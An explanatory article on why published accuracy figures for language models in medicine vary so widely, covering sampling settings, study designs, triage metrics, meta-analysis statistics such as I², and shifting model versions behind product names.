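# Why published accuracy figures for language models in medicine disagree so widely

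## How a study turns a model's answers into an accuracy figure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people now ask them about medical matters such as chest pain and drug doses. Since 2022, medical researchers have been testing how often the replies are right. Most of their studies report an accuracy figure, which is the share of test items on which the researchers counted the model's answer as correct. The published figures range from very low to nearly perfect, sometimes for the same model.

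Accuracy figures disagree partly because models differ and change. The rest of the disagreement comes from researchers, who decide which questions to ask, how to ask them, which answers to count as correct, and what total to divide the number of correct answers by. Two competent teams can make all of these decisions differently.

### What a model does with a question

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to score possible next tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model produces an answer. The model takes in the text so far and scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

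The prompt is the text the model starts from. It contains the user's question and usually other text, such as instructions from the company or the researcher, earlier turns of the conversation, or documents retrieved by a search. The scores depend on the whole prompt, so adding a single sentence, such as "answer in one word" or "you are an emergency physician", can shift the probabilities of everything that follows.

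With z for a token's score and T for a setting known as temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal give a simplified example with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. When the program samples, it picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the top token would begin the advice "Call an ambulance" and the second "Make an appointment". At temperature 1, about one run in five would then start with the appointment advice, and the rest of the answer would tend to agree with it because the model chooses each new token based on the text so far.

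At temperature zero the program always takes the top token. Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, a primer for clinicians, recommended this setting to get deterministic results. But the results are deterministic only if every other condition stays fixed too, and on a commercial service that isn't the case. The service processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds up long columns of decimals. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, the totals then differ in their last digits. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, that can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, after which the two answers may diverge.

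*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this numerical variation on several kinds of chip and found that it matters little for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8. This suggests that reruns will agree on textbook cases and differ on borderline ones. Providers also sometimes replace a model without changing its name, in which case the rerun tests a different model.

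### One question on its way through a study

A hypothetical patient asks a language model, "I'm 58. Since this morning I get a tight feeling in my chest when I climb the stairs, and it spreads to my jaw. It stops when I sit down. What should I do?" A research team wants to know whether the model directs people like this to the right level of care. Doctors call this triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. The team uses three levels: emergency care, a doctor's appointment, or self-care at home.

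The team has to pick a model and specify the exact version, because the name "ChatGPT" covers many releases. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, which tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lists GPT-4o twice, once as a release dated November 20, 2024, and once as a "latest" version with no date. It also lists GPT-4o Mini, from a lower tier of OpenAI's range, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers. All of these are now superseded, and readers of a paper that named only "GPT-4o" would not know which version was tested.

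The team also chooses the configuration, meaning the prompt, reasoning mode, tools and sampling settings. It can paste in only the patient's words, or it can add the three levels and require the model to choose exactly one. Jin and colleagues list further options, including adding a few solved examples to the prompt, asking the model to reason step by step, supplying passages that a search engine retrieves from guidelines, and giving the model access to a medical calculator. The team can usually control the temperature through the programming interface that developers use, but not through a chat website. However, according to *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 has no meaningful temperature setting, and the researcher chooses a level of reasoning effort instead.

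The research team also chooses the questions, such as the one about chest pain, and their source largely determines what kind of study it is. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature into exam-style tasks, simulated scenarios and work with real patient data, and counts randomised trials separately within the real-data group.

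An exam benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions, usually multiple choice, with an answer key and a scoring rule. A program can mark the answers, so the benchmark scales easily. Jin and colleagues would use it only to screen out weak models, because clinicians seeing real patients are not given a list of possible answers.

A vignette study uses short written descriptions of patients, made or adapted for the test. The chest-pain question could be one of these. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) drew 507 vignettes at random from a Kenyan pool of 5,107 and had blinded panels of physicians rate the answers. Many other studies take their vignettes from textbooks.

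A study on patient records tests the model, usually retrospectively, on information that hospitals collected about real people. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* used the records of heart valve patients to test how a model chose between two operations. The model's answers in such a study don't affect anyone's treatment.

A randomised trial assigns people at random to have the model's help or not, then compares their decisions or health outcomes. The result measures how the people and the model perform together, since a user can ignore good advice or fail to mention an important symptom.

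In *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) treat several of these designs as successive stages, with vignettes to find promising tools, then tests with users, then a clinical trial. Symptom checkers are apps that give laypeople a possible diagnosis and triage advice, but the framework also covers language models. Kopka and Feufel criticize the usual vignettes because clinicians mostly write them afterwards, knowing the diagnosis and test results, which makes the cases tidier than what a worried person types at home. The team must also decide how many cases to use and in what mix. Kopka and Feufel suggest at least 45, but acknowledge that this is a practical minimum and that no evidence shows it is the ideal size.

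The team then collects the model's answer, which can vary each time it asks. Suppose it asks the chest-pain question ten times, and the model replies "call an ambulance" seven times and "see your doctor this week" three times. Averaging the ten runs gives the item a score of 0.7, while a majority vote gives it 1. A team that asked only once would record either 1 or 0, with a 30% chance of 0. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, argue for analysing several responses rather than one. Kopka and Feufel favour the majority vote when several people enter the same case into a tool. The drawback of using it for a language model is that the score leaves out the three wrong answers, although a patient who asks once may get one of them.

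To mark a model's answer, the team needs a reference answer that it treats as correct. An exam comes with an answer key. For vignettes, Kopka and Feufel recommend two panels of physicians who rate the cases independently and then discuss their disagreements. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* turned a European treatment guideline into an algorithm and used its output as the reference. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* used real emergency department conversations and took the triage level a nurse had assigned as the reference. When the researchers reviewed cases where the leading models all differed from the nurse, they concluded that the nurse had been wrong in a few of them. A team can also judge a triage level by whether the patient went on to have an outcome that called for urgent care, as *Validation of the Gothenburg obstetric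 triage system* did.

Suppose the panel settles on "emergency" for the man with the tight chest, and the model has written "see a doctor today". Somebody has to assign that answer to one of the three levels, and it will be marked correct only if it counts as emergency care. Kopka and Feufel suggest counting advice to seek care within a day as non-emergency care, then rerunning the analysis with it counted as emergency care to see whether the results hold. When the answer is a longer text, a doctor or another language model may grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

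Finally, the team averages the scores for all its items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two things this average can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for generalized accuracy because the team might have drawn other items. Readers of a medical paper nearly always want to know the generalized accuracy, since future patients will not be the ones described in the test questions.

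### The same answers, several percentages

Suppose the team ends up with 100 cases, and the model's advice falls out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Reference answer | Model: emergency | Model: appointment | Model: home care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Appointment | 5 | 43 | 2 | 50 |
| Home care | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 11 | 50 | 39 | 100 |

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. Here, that is 6 + 43 + 36 = 85 out of 100, or 85%, so the error rate is 15%. Sensitivity is the share of cases of one kind that the model correctly identifies. For emergencies, it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A press release could cite the 85% and a critic the 60%, and both figures would be correct.

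Under-triage is advice to seek care less urgently than the reference answer requires, and over-triage is advice to seek it more urgently. The table shows six under-triaged cases (3 + 1 + 2) and nine over-triaged ones (5 + 0 + 4). The under-triage rate is 6% across all 100 cases, but 40 of those needed only home care, the least urgent option, so a model could not under-triage them. The rate is 10% among the other 60 cases and 40% among the ten emergencies.

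Trauma surgeons faced this problem long before language models. One of their standard methods, the Cribari matrix, calculates under-triage by dividing the number of severely injured patients who got no full trauma alert by the number of all patients who got no alert. If emergency advice counts as the alert, the invented table gives 4 out of 89, or 4.5%. Holmberg, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, calculated under-triage both ways for Swedish hospitals. The same 47 patients were 11.2% of those without an alert and 28.8% of those with severe injuries. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, a study of injured children, cites the criticism that the Cribari matrix understates under-triage when most injuries are minor, and divides by the number of severe cases instead.

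Studies also define over-triage differently. *Calculating trauma triage precision* divides the false alarms by all patients for whom the hospital called the trauma team. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* divides them by all patients with minor injuries. For the emergency column of the invented table, the first definition gives 5 out of 11, or 45%, and the second gives 5 out of 90, or about 6%.

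The mix of cases also changes the headline accuracy figure, even if the model's behaviour at each level of urgency stays the same. A widely copied set of 45 vignettes from 2015 has 15 cases at each of three levels. With that mix, emergencies rise from a tenth of the cases to a third, the invented model's accuracy drops from 85% to about 79%, and its under-triage rate over all cases rises from 6% to about 15%.

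Less obvious decisions about counting also change the accuracy figure. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* excluded vignettes on which an app gave no advice from the denominator. Under that rule, a model that declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 68 of the other 80 right has an accuracy of 85%. Counting unanswered questions as wrong would give 68%. Merging urgency levels can also hide errors. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared an app with professionals on a numbered urgency scale, then grouped categories 2 and 3 as urgent and 4 and 5 as non-urgent. If a professional puts a patient in category 2 and the app chooses 3, this is under-triage on the full scale but counts as correct after grouping. Some researchers count under-triage only where it could have done harm, and the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage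 tools in primary care* suggests that one study's low under-triage rate may reflect such a strict definition.

For the man on the stairs, the number that matters is the share of emergencies the model misses. The under-triage rate over all cases depends heavily on how many mild complaints the team included. Sensitivity, the share of emergencies the model catches, is not enough on its own, because a model that sent everybody to the emergency department would score 100% on it but have an accuracy of only 10% on the invented cases. It is therefore useful to report several measures together. Kopka and Feufel's reporting checklist for this kind of study includes overall accuracy, accuracy at each level, the safety of the advice and the tendency to over-triage.

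## How far apart the published figures are, and how much of the spread is chance

Vaishya and colleagues asked Bard, a Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, 120 multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. Another team measured Bard's accuracy at 76% and ChatGPT-4's at 83%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) cite this contradiction in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, a review of 168 studies.

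To get a general picture, reviewers pool many such results in a meta-analysis, which averages the accuracy figures and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Most reviewers use a random-effects model, which allows the true accuracy to differ from study to study.

### Three pooled reviews

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of diagnosis published between June 2018 and June 2024. GPT-4 appears in 54 of them and GPT-3.5 in 40. Overall accuracy was 52.1% (95% confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%).

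That interval describes the uncertainty of the average, and individual studies lie much further apart. If each of the 83 studies had contributed one result with equal weight, an interval this wide would imply a standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average) of about 23 percentage points.

Takita and colleagues looked for the causes with a statistical model that adjusted for medical specialty, free-text or multiple-choice format, risk of bias, publication status and whether the test cases could have been in the language model's training data. These factors accounted for 45.2% of the heterogeneity, the variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. The reviewers rated 63 of the 83 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets and undisclosed training data, but the low-risk studies alone gave much the same result. *In the search for the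 perfect prompt in medical AI queries* suggests prompts as another possible cause. Takita and colleagues could not analyse prompts because most studies did not report them in a standard way, and when a study had tried several, they averaged the results.

Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions*, pooled 39 studies from a January 2025 search. Average accuracy was 63.7% (confidence interval 60.3% to 67.1%). Results for ChatGPT-4 alone ranged from 25.6%, on 30 open-ended questions about prosthodontics (crowns, bridges and dentures), to 93.8%, on 16 questions from a licensing exam.

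Dashti and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of about 30% to 92%, the range in which the true accuracy in a new, similar study would plausibly fall. They suggest that the heterogeneity comes from the format of the questions, whether they describe a clinical scenario, and who wrote them. In 21 of the 39 studies, the researchers wrote the questions themselves, so their choice of topics, wording and difficulty could raise or lower the accuracy figure. These explanations are plausible, but the studies reported such details too inconsistently to test them statistically.

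*Large language model use in clinical oncology* (Carl, Schramm and colleagues, 2024), an older review of cancer medicine, pooled 27 studies published up to March 2024. In studies that tested a single model, GPT-3.5's accuracy averaged 63.6% with a standard deviation of 23 points, and GPT-4's averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 16. Both models are long superseded, but the figures still show that results can vary widely among studies of the same named model.

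Carl and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in models, prompting, cancer type and grading. They counted 26 different terms for correctness across the 34 studies in their wider review. They also suggest that some teams tested recall of medical facts and others tested reasoning. Studies reported their procedure for asking the questions less completely than any other part, and only 12 of the 34 asked their questions more than once.

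### How much difference chance can make

Some of this spread would exist even if every team tested the same model in the same way, because one team's questions will happen to be easier than another's.

Suppose that a model would answer a share p of all the questions in some large pool correctly, and a team draws n of them independently at random. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the team's accuracy figure and p, is

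SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error on a 30-question test is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. About 95% of such studies would report an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is between 54% and 86%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points and the range is 67% to 73%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions.

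Two teams that use 30 questions each can get very different results by chance alone. The standard error of the difference between their results is about 12 percentage points, so one pair of such studies in twenty would differ by more than 23 points.

Many medical studies are this small. In the diagnostic review by Takita and colleagues, 20 of the 83 studies had fewer than 30 cases, the smallest had six, and about half had 60 or fewer. Chen and colleagues found samples below 30 in at least a quarter of the 4,609 studies they reviewed. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* (Cheverko, Mavrych and colleagues, 2026) collected 207 accuracy figures from 41 studies of basic biomedical subjects, and the median number of questions was 31.

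But chance can't account for the largest disagreements. The two extreme results for ChatGPT-4 in dentistry are 68 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is only about 10 points, even though the studies had just 30 and 16 questions. The formula doesn't work for Bard's perfect score, because it gives a standard error of zero when p is 1. But the probability that a model that is right 76% of the time would answer all of 120 independent questions correctly is 0.76 to the power of 120, which is less than one in 100 trillion.

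In the oncology review, the median study asked 51 questions. With that many questions and a true accuracy of 78%, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with the 16 that Carl and colleagues found for GPT-4. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so by this rough calculation chance accounts for about a seventh of the variance (6²/16²), and real differences between the studies account for the rest.

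### What I-squared measures

Meta-analysts usually express this division with a statistic called I². Julian Higgins and three co-authors popularised it in *Measuring inconsistency in meta-analyses* (2003), where they defined it as the share of the variation in study results, in percent, that heterogeneity accounts for and chance does not.

The calculation starts from another statistic, Cochran's Q. For each study, the analyst takes the distance between its result and the weighted average, squares it and divides it by the square of the study's standard error. Q is the sum of these values. If chance were the only source of variation, Q would on average be about equal to the degrees of freedom, df, which is the number of studies minus one. Then

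I² = 100% × (Q − df) / Q

If Q is smaller than df, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts replace with 0%.

*Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* gives a second form of the definition, I² = τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across studies and σ is a typical standard error. Dashti and colleagues report an I² of 91.5% for the dental studies. Converted from their transformed scale, their estimate of τ is about 16 percentage points, and a study with about 90 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. These values give an I² of 16² / (5² + 16²), or about 91%.

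The same example shows why a high I² doesn't necessarily mean large differences. If every dental study had asked 1,000 questions, σ would be about 1.5 points and I² would be 99%, although the studies would disagree as much as before. With ten questions each, I² would be close to 50%. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this by simulation in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*. When they artificially enlarged the studies in a real meta-analysis, I² rose rapidly to nearly 100% while the estimates of τ² stayed the same on average.

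Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, therefore advise against using I² to measure how much results differ. They cite an overview of 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, in which the median I² was 96.9%. The usual labels of low, moderate and high for I² values of 25%, 50% and 75% were meant for randomised trials, not accuracy figures. To describe the spread, Higgins and López-López recommend τ or a prediction interval. For the dental studies, a range of 30% to 92% is much more informative than an I² of 91.5%.

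### The oncology review's I-squared of 0%

Carl and colleagues report an I² of 0% for the studies that tested a single model and interpret it as "indicating a substantial variability". They report 21% for the studies that compared several models and take this as a sign of immense variability. They also list high heterogeneity that resulted in a low I² as a limitation of their review.

An I² of 0% means that the results differ no more than chance would make them differ, and a higher I² means that more of the variation is due to something other than chance. In *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, a small meta-analysis, all of the studies rated 100% of the answers as relevant, and I² for relevance was 0%. Accuracy ranged from 70% to 100%, and I² was 85%.

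A low I² can coexist with large differences between studies only when the studies are so small that chance could have produced those differences. The calculation above showed that the oncology studies, though small, are too large for chance to explain their differences.

A more direct check is possible with the numbers in the review's own table. It lists four studies that tested only GPT-4 and reported a suitable percentage:

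- Ozgor and colleagues asked 210 questions about urological cancers, and about 65% of the answers received the top quality score.
- Lechien and colleagues used 20 patients with head and neck cancer and judged GPT-4 accurate in 65% of the cases.
- Kuşcu and colleagues asked 154 questions about head and neck cancer and reported an accuracy of 86.3%.
- Gebrael and colleagues used the records of 56 emergency patients with prostate cancer and reported a sensitivity of 95.7% for deciding who needed admission.

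These four figures have a plain average of 78.0% and a standard deviation of 16 points. Both values match the review exactly, so these are very probably the results behind it. Standard errors from the formula for p and n give a Q of about 56 with three degrees of freedom and an I² of about 95%. The figure from Gebrael and colleagues is the least certain input because it is a sensitivity, which covers only those of the 56 patients who needed admission. Without it, I² is still 92%.

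The reported 0% also covers the GPT-3.5 studies, but their figures are even further apart. Lombardo and colleagues graded 26% of 195 answers about prostate cancer as completely correct, while Marchi and colleagues reported 92% accuracy on 68 questions about head and neck cancer.

So the 0% is almost certainly a calculation error. It could have come from entering p(1 − p) as each study's variance without dividing by the number of questions. For the four GPT-4 studies, that would give a Q of about 0.6 and an I² of 0%. We can't confirm this because Carl and colleagues name their software and a random-effects model but not the variances they entered. Their conclusion that the studies vary enormously is correct, but a reader who knows I² and sees only the 0% could conclude that the oncology studies agree.

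The four studies also used the same label for different measures. One measured answer quality, two measured accuracy by different methods, and one measured sensitivity. Gebrael and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly identified nearly all the patients who needed admission but only 18.2% of those who could go home. The 78.0% average across the four studies mixes these measures, so it isn't GPT-4's accuracy at any particular task.

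### Asking the same questions again

*Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* put the same 335 questions to each of three older models five times. GPT-4 scored between 80% and 82%, GPT-3.5 between 60% and 62%, and Meta's Llama-2 between 51% and 54%.

The individual answers were much less stable than these totals. GPT-3.5 gave the same response from one attempt to the next on only 67% to 79% of the questions. From the first attempt to the second, the total fell by only 7, from 208 to 201. Over the same two attempts, 20 wrong answers became right, so 27 right answers must have become wrong.

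A model's answers also vary between runs on practical tasks. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model classified 408 items from knee replacement patients' cases in three separate runs. The overall scores were similar, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of the items.

Newer models still vary, some much more than others. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* ran 54 cases three times and graded each answer out of 15 points. For GPT-5.1, the standard deviation between answers to the same case averaged 2.69 points, more than the 1.5 points the researchers considered clinically important. The average was 1.36 for Gemini 3 Pro and between 1.03 and 1.13 for the remaining models. On one case, GPT-5.1's scores were 11 points apart. Its average score was unremarkable,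 so a study reporting only averages would have missed this variation.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that responses varied less on real cases of rare disease, which might be expected to be harder, than on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Less variation does not mean the responses were more accurate, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

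*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the total variance of a test result into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which comes from different answers to a fixed question. If q is the model's chance of getting a particular question right and the team asks each of n questions K times, the variance of the accuracy figure is

(variance of q across questions + average of q(1 − q) / K) / n

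With one run, this variance equals p(1 − p) / n, the square of the standard error given earlier, so the usual formula already includes run-to-run variation. More runs shrink only the part of the variance that is divided by K.

On the radiation exam, 47 of GPT-3.5's 335 answers switched between right and wrong from the first attempt to the second. This implies that the average q(1 − q), the variance from rerunning the same question, is about 0.07 out of a total variance of 0.24. The standard error from one run is 2.7 points, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 2.2. Reducing it much further would require more questions.

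Some published confidence intervals seem too narrow for the number of questions asked. The table in the dental review lists an interval of 22.9% to 28.6% for the 25.6% result, which came from 30 questions. An interval that narrow would normally require about 900 independent answers, so the researchers probably asked each question many times and counted every answer separately. If so, the interval describes only accuracy on those 30 questions.

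### What a pooled average can mean

A pooled average summarises what researchers had published by a certain date. The 52.1% from Takita and colleagues is a fair estimate of the accuracy a typical study of AI diagnosis reported up to mid-2024. It isn't the accuracy of any one model, and it depends on which models researchers tested most. If half of the results in a review came from an old model that scores 40% and half from a new one that scores 85%, the average would be 62.5%. That figure is wrong for both models, and it would fall if more papers on the old model came out.

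Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues scored models on a scale where values near 1 mean a top ranking. Gemini scored 0.96 for triage and classification but 0.28 for naming the single most likely diagnosis. Someone choosing a tool for one of these tasks would learn little from a combined figure.

A narrow confidence interval or a stable average doesn't show that the studies agree. Dashti and colleagues found that leaving out any one study changed their average by less than 2 points, and they took this as evidence that it was robust. But an average over 39 studies will usually be this stable however much the studies disagree. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues warn that random-effects results need careful interpretation, and they recommend prediction intervals to show the variation between studies (*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard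 handbook for medical reviewers).

Comparing one pooled average with another is also risky. Dashti and colleagues compare their 63.7% with the 56% from a review of medical questions and conclude that models do better in dentistry. But the two reviews pooled different studies, each with its own mix of models, question formats and grading methods, and any of these could produce an 8-point gap.

Pooled data are more useful for investigating why results differ. Among the OpenAI models in the review by Cheverko and colleagues, the model version explained about 55% of the variance in accuracy. No other factor they tested, including the source of the questions and whether the answers were likely to be online, explained more than 3%. Method may matter more than these figures suggest, because the reviewers had already removed many differences in it. They accepted only multiple-choice questions in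 English, put to commercial models without worked examples or special training, and counted only the first run.

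## Which model was tested

Accuracy on medical licensing exams can differ widely between model versions. *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies from 2023 and 2024. Average accuracy was 72% (95% confidence interval 70% to 75%), and individual results ranged from 43% for GPT-3.5 to 90% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 averaged 81%, Microsoft's Bing 79%, Claude 74%, Gemini (including Bard) 70%, and GPT-3.5 60%. The data consist of 63 results for these five kinds of model, though Nouri and colleagues describe them as covering 63 different models, and 53 of the results are for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The pooled figure of 72% equals the average of the five figures weighted by their number of results, so it depends on the mix of models.

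### Two generations on the same questions

Some of the 21-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could come from the exams, because many teams tested only one of the two models. It is fairer to put the same questions to both. Bicknell, Funk, Guillen-Grima and Flores-Cohaila, each with colleagues, did this, and Nouri and colleagues list their results:

| Study | Country | Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gap in points |
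|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicknell and colleagues | US | 750 | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Funk and colleagues | Germany | 2,700 | 58% | 86% | 28 |
| Guillen-Grima and colleagues | Spain | 182 | 63% | 87% | 24 |
| Flores-Cohaila and colleagues | Peru | 180 | 77% | 86% | 9 |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in all four studies, and by more than chance would explain. Even the 9-point gap in the Peruvian study is about twice its standard error. But the gaps differ from one another by more than chance would explain, too. GPT-4 scored about the same in each study, while GPT-3.5 did much better on the Peruvian questions than on the others. So readers can't update an old accuracy figure by adding a fixed number of points for each model generation.

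Licensing questions can no longer distinguish between the best models. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark of licensing-style questions. Two models that both score close to 100% on MedQA may still differ a lot on harder work.

### Current models and their tiers

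OpenAI publishes HealthBench scores in its system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany its models. HealthBench is a family of benchmarks that grades replies in health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. The scores are out of 100 and are not accuracy figures. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' use of chatbots, and HealthBench Consensus counts only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

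The table below combines two OpenAI cards from 2026. *GPT-5.6* describes the August update of that model family, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* is from September.

| Model | Card | Professional | HealthBench | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | August | 32.9 | 49.6 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 38.4 | 51.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August | 44.1 | 53.3 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 54.0 | 55.0 | 95.5 |
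| GPT-5.5 | September | 51.8 | 56.5 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | September | 55.7 | 55.8 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | September | 57.7 | 57.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 60.5 | 57.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 64.7 | 58.3 | 95.5 |

Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that OpenAI released together. It calls Sol its flagship, Terra a lower-cost option, and Luna its fastest and most cost-efficient model. Their Professional scores in the September card follow the same order.

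Whether such gaps exceed chance depends on the standard error of an average score, which is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores across n cases. OpenAI's tables don't give s. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results. If s is 35 points, a deliberately cautious guess, one model's score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the gap between two models must be about 4.2 points to exceed chance. The real threshold is probably lower, because all the models answered the same cases.

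By this standard, Sol's 4.8-point lead over Luna is real, but Terra's place between them is uncertain. Astra's lead over Sol is right at the threshold, and the 12.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra is far above it.

On Consensus, all nine scores lie between 94.6 and 95.6, so a team that used only this benchmark would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters. The same models differ by up to 32 points on Professional.

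Scores on Professional probably overstate progress somewhat. OpenAI selected cases that were difficult for its recent models, making such cases about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool of 15,079, according to the benchmark's abstract as reproduced by Wizwand. A model fails some cases by chance, and a set selected for its failures contains many of these. A later model, or another company's model, wasn't used to select the cases, so it would score higher even if it were no better overall.

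OpenAI has run the same benchmark on other companies' models. Wizwand's May 2026 list gives 48.1 for GPT-5.4, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vellum, which reproduced OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, gives 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, nearly the same as Sol's score. OpenAI built the benchmark and competes with these companies, so independent reruns would be valuable.

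LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Fable 5 at 66.0, about 5 points higher. OpenAI subtracts points for long replies, which would explain the difference if replies averaged about 3,700 characters.

None of these scores covers the newest models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026, and Anthropic and Google have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

### What "ChatGPT" refers to

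ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI decides which model answers in it. The model depends on the date, the user's subscription and the part of the product they are using.

Research teams that used ChatGPT at different times in 2026 could all truthfully write that they had tested "ChatGPT", although the models they tested could score anywhere from about 33 to about 65 on Professional. A team with a free account would have got GPT-5.3 Instant (32.9) in April and GPT-5.5 Instant (38.4) by June. On August 6, OpenAI replaced that model with an updated Sol (54.0) for Plus and Pro subscribers and a different default, evidently Luna (44.1), for free users. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that paying users would get Astra (64.7) but did not mention the free plan.

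In August, the free and paid models differed by 9.9 points on Professional, much more than chance would explain, but by only 1.7 points on the original HealthBench and 0.7 on Consensus. A study that uses a free account may therefore underestimate the paid product considerably on hard clinical questions and hardly at all on basic ones.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the free GPT-5.5 Instant about level with the company's best reasoning models before the August update, based on an aggregate of health evaluations that included Professional. This doesn't fit well with the two models' system cards, which report Professional scores of 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 51.8 for GPT-5.5. The other tests in the aggregate may have narrowed the gap, or OpenAI may have used different settings for the two cards.

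OpenAI also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. This suggests that the free product can change a lot between a study's design and the end of testing. But the figure comes from OpenAI's monitoring of real conversations, so the questions weren't the same before and after.

A version number may not identify a model either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduces GPT-5.2 as a family with separate Instant and Thinking models. One model can also appear in several products. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for medical staff.

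Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, won't perform certain high-risk tasks in biology. A test that included questions about dangerous pathogens could therefore produce different accuracy figures for Fable and Mythos.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Developers run most of these models on their own servers, where users can't inspect them. A developer can replace a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), change its instructions and safeguards, or send some questions to another model without changing the name.

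After the August update, ordinary chats used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and ChatGPT Work still used the July version. OpenAI's August card labels the two versions by month, but its September card lists only "GPT-5.6 Sol", with a general note that scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models.

Sol's Professional score differs by 6.5 points between the two cards, and Luna's differs by 11.6. The cause could be the model version or the settings, such as how long the model reasoned before answering. The gap between Luna's two scores is larger than the gap between Luna and Sol on either card, so someone who took Luna's score from September and Sol's from August would conclude that Luna, the cheapest model, was better than Sol.

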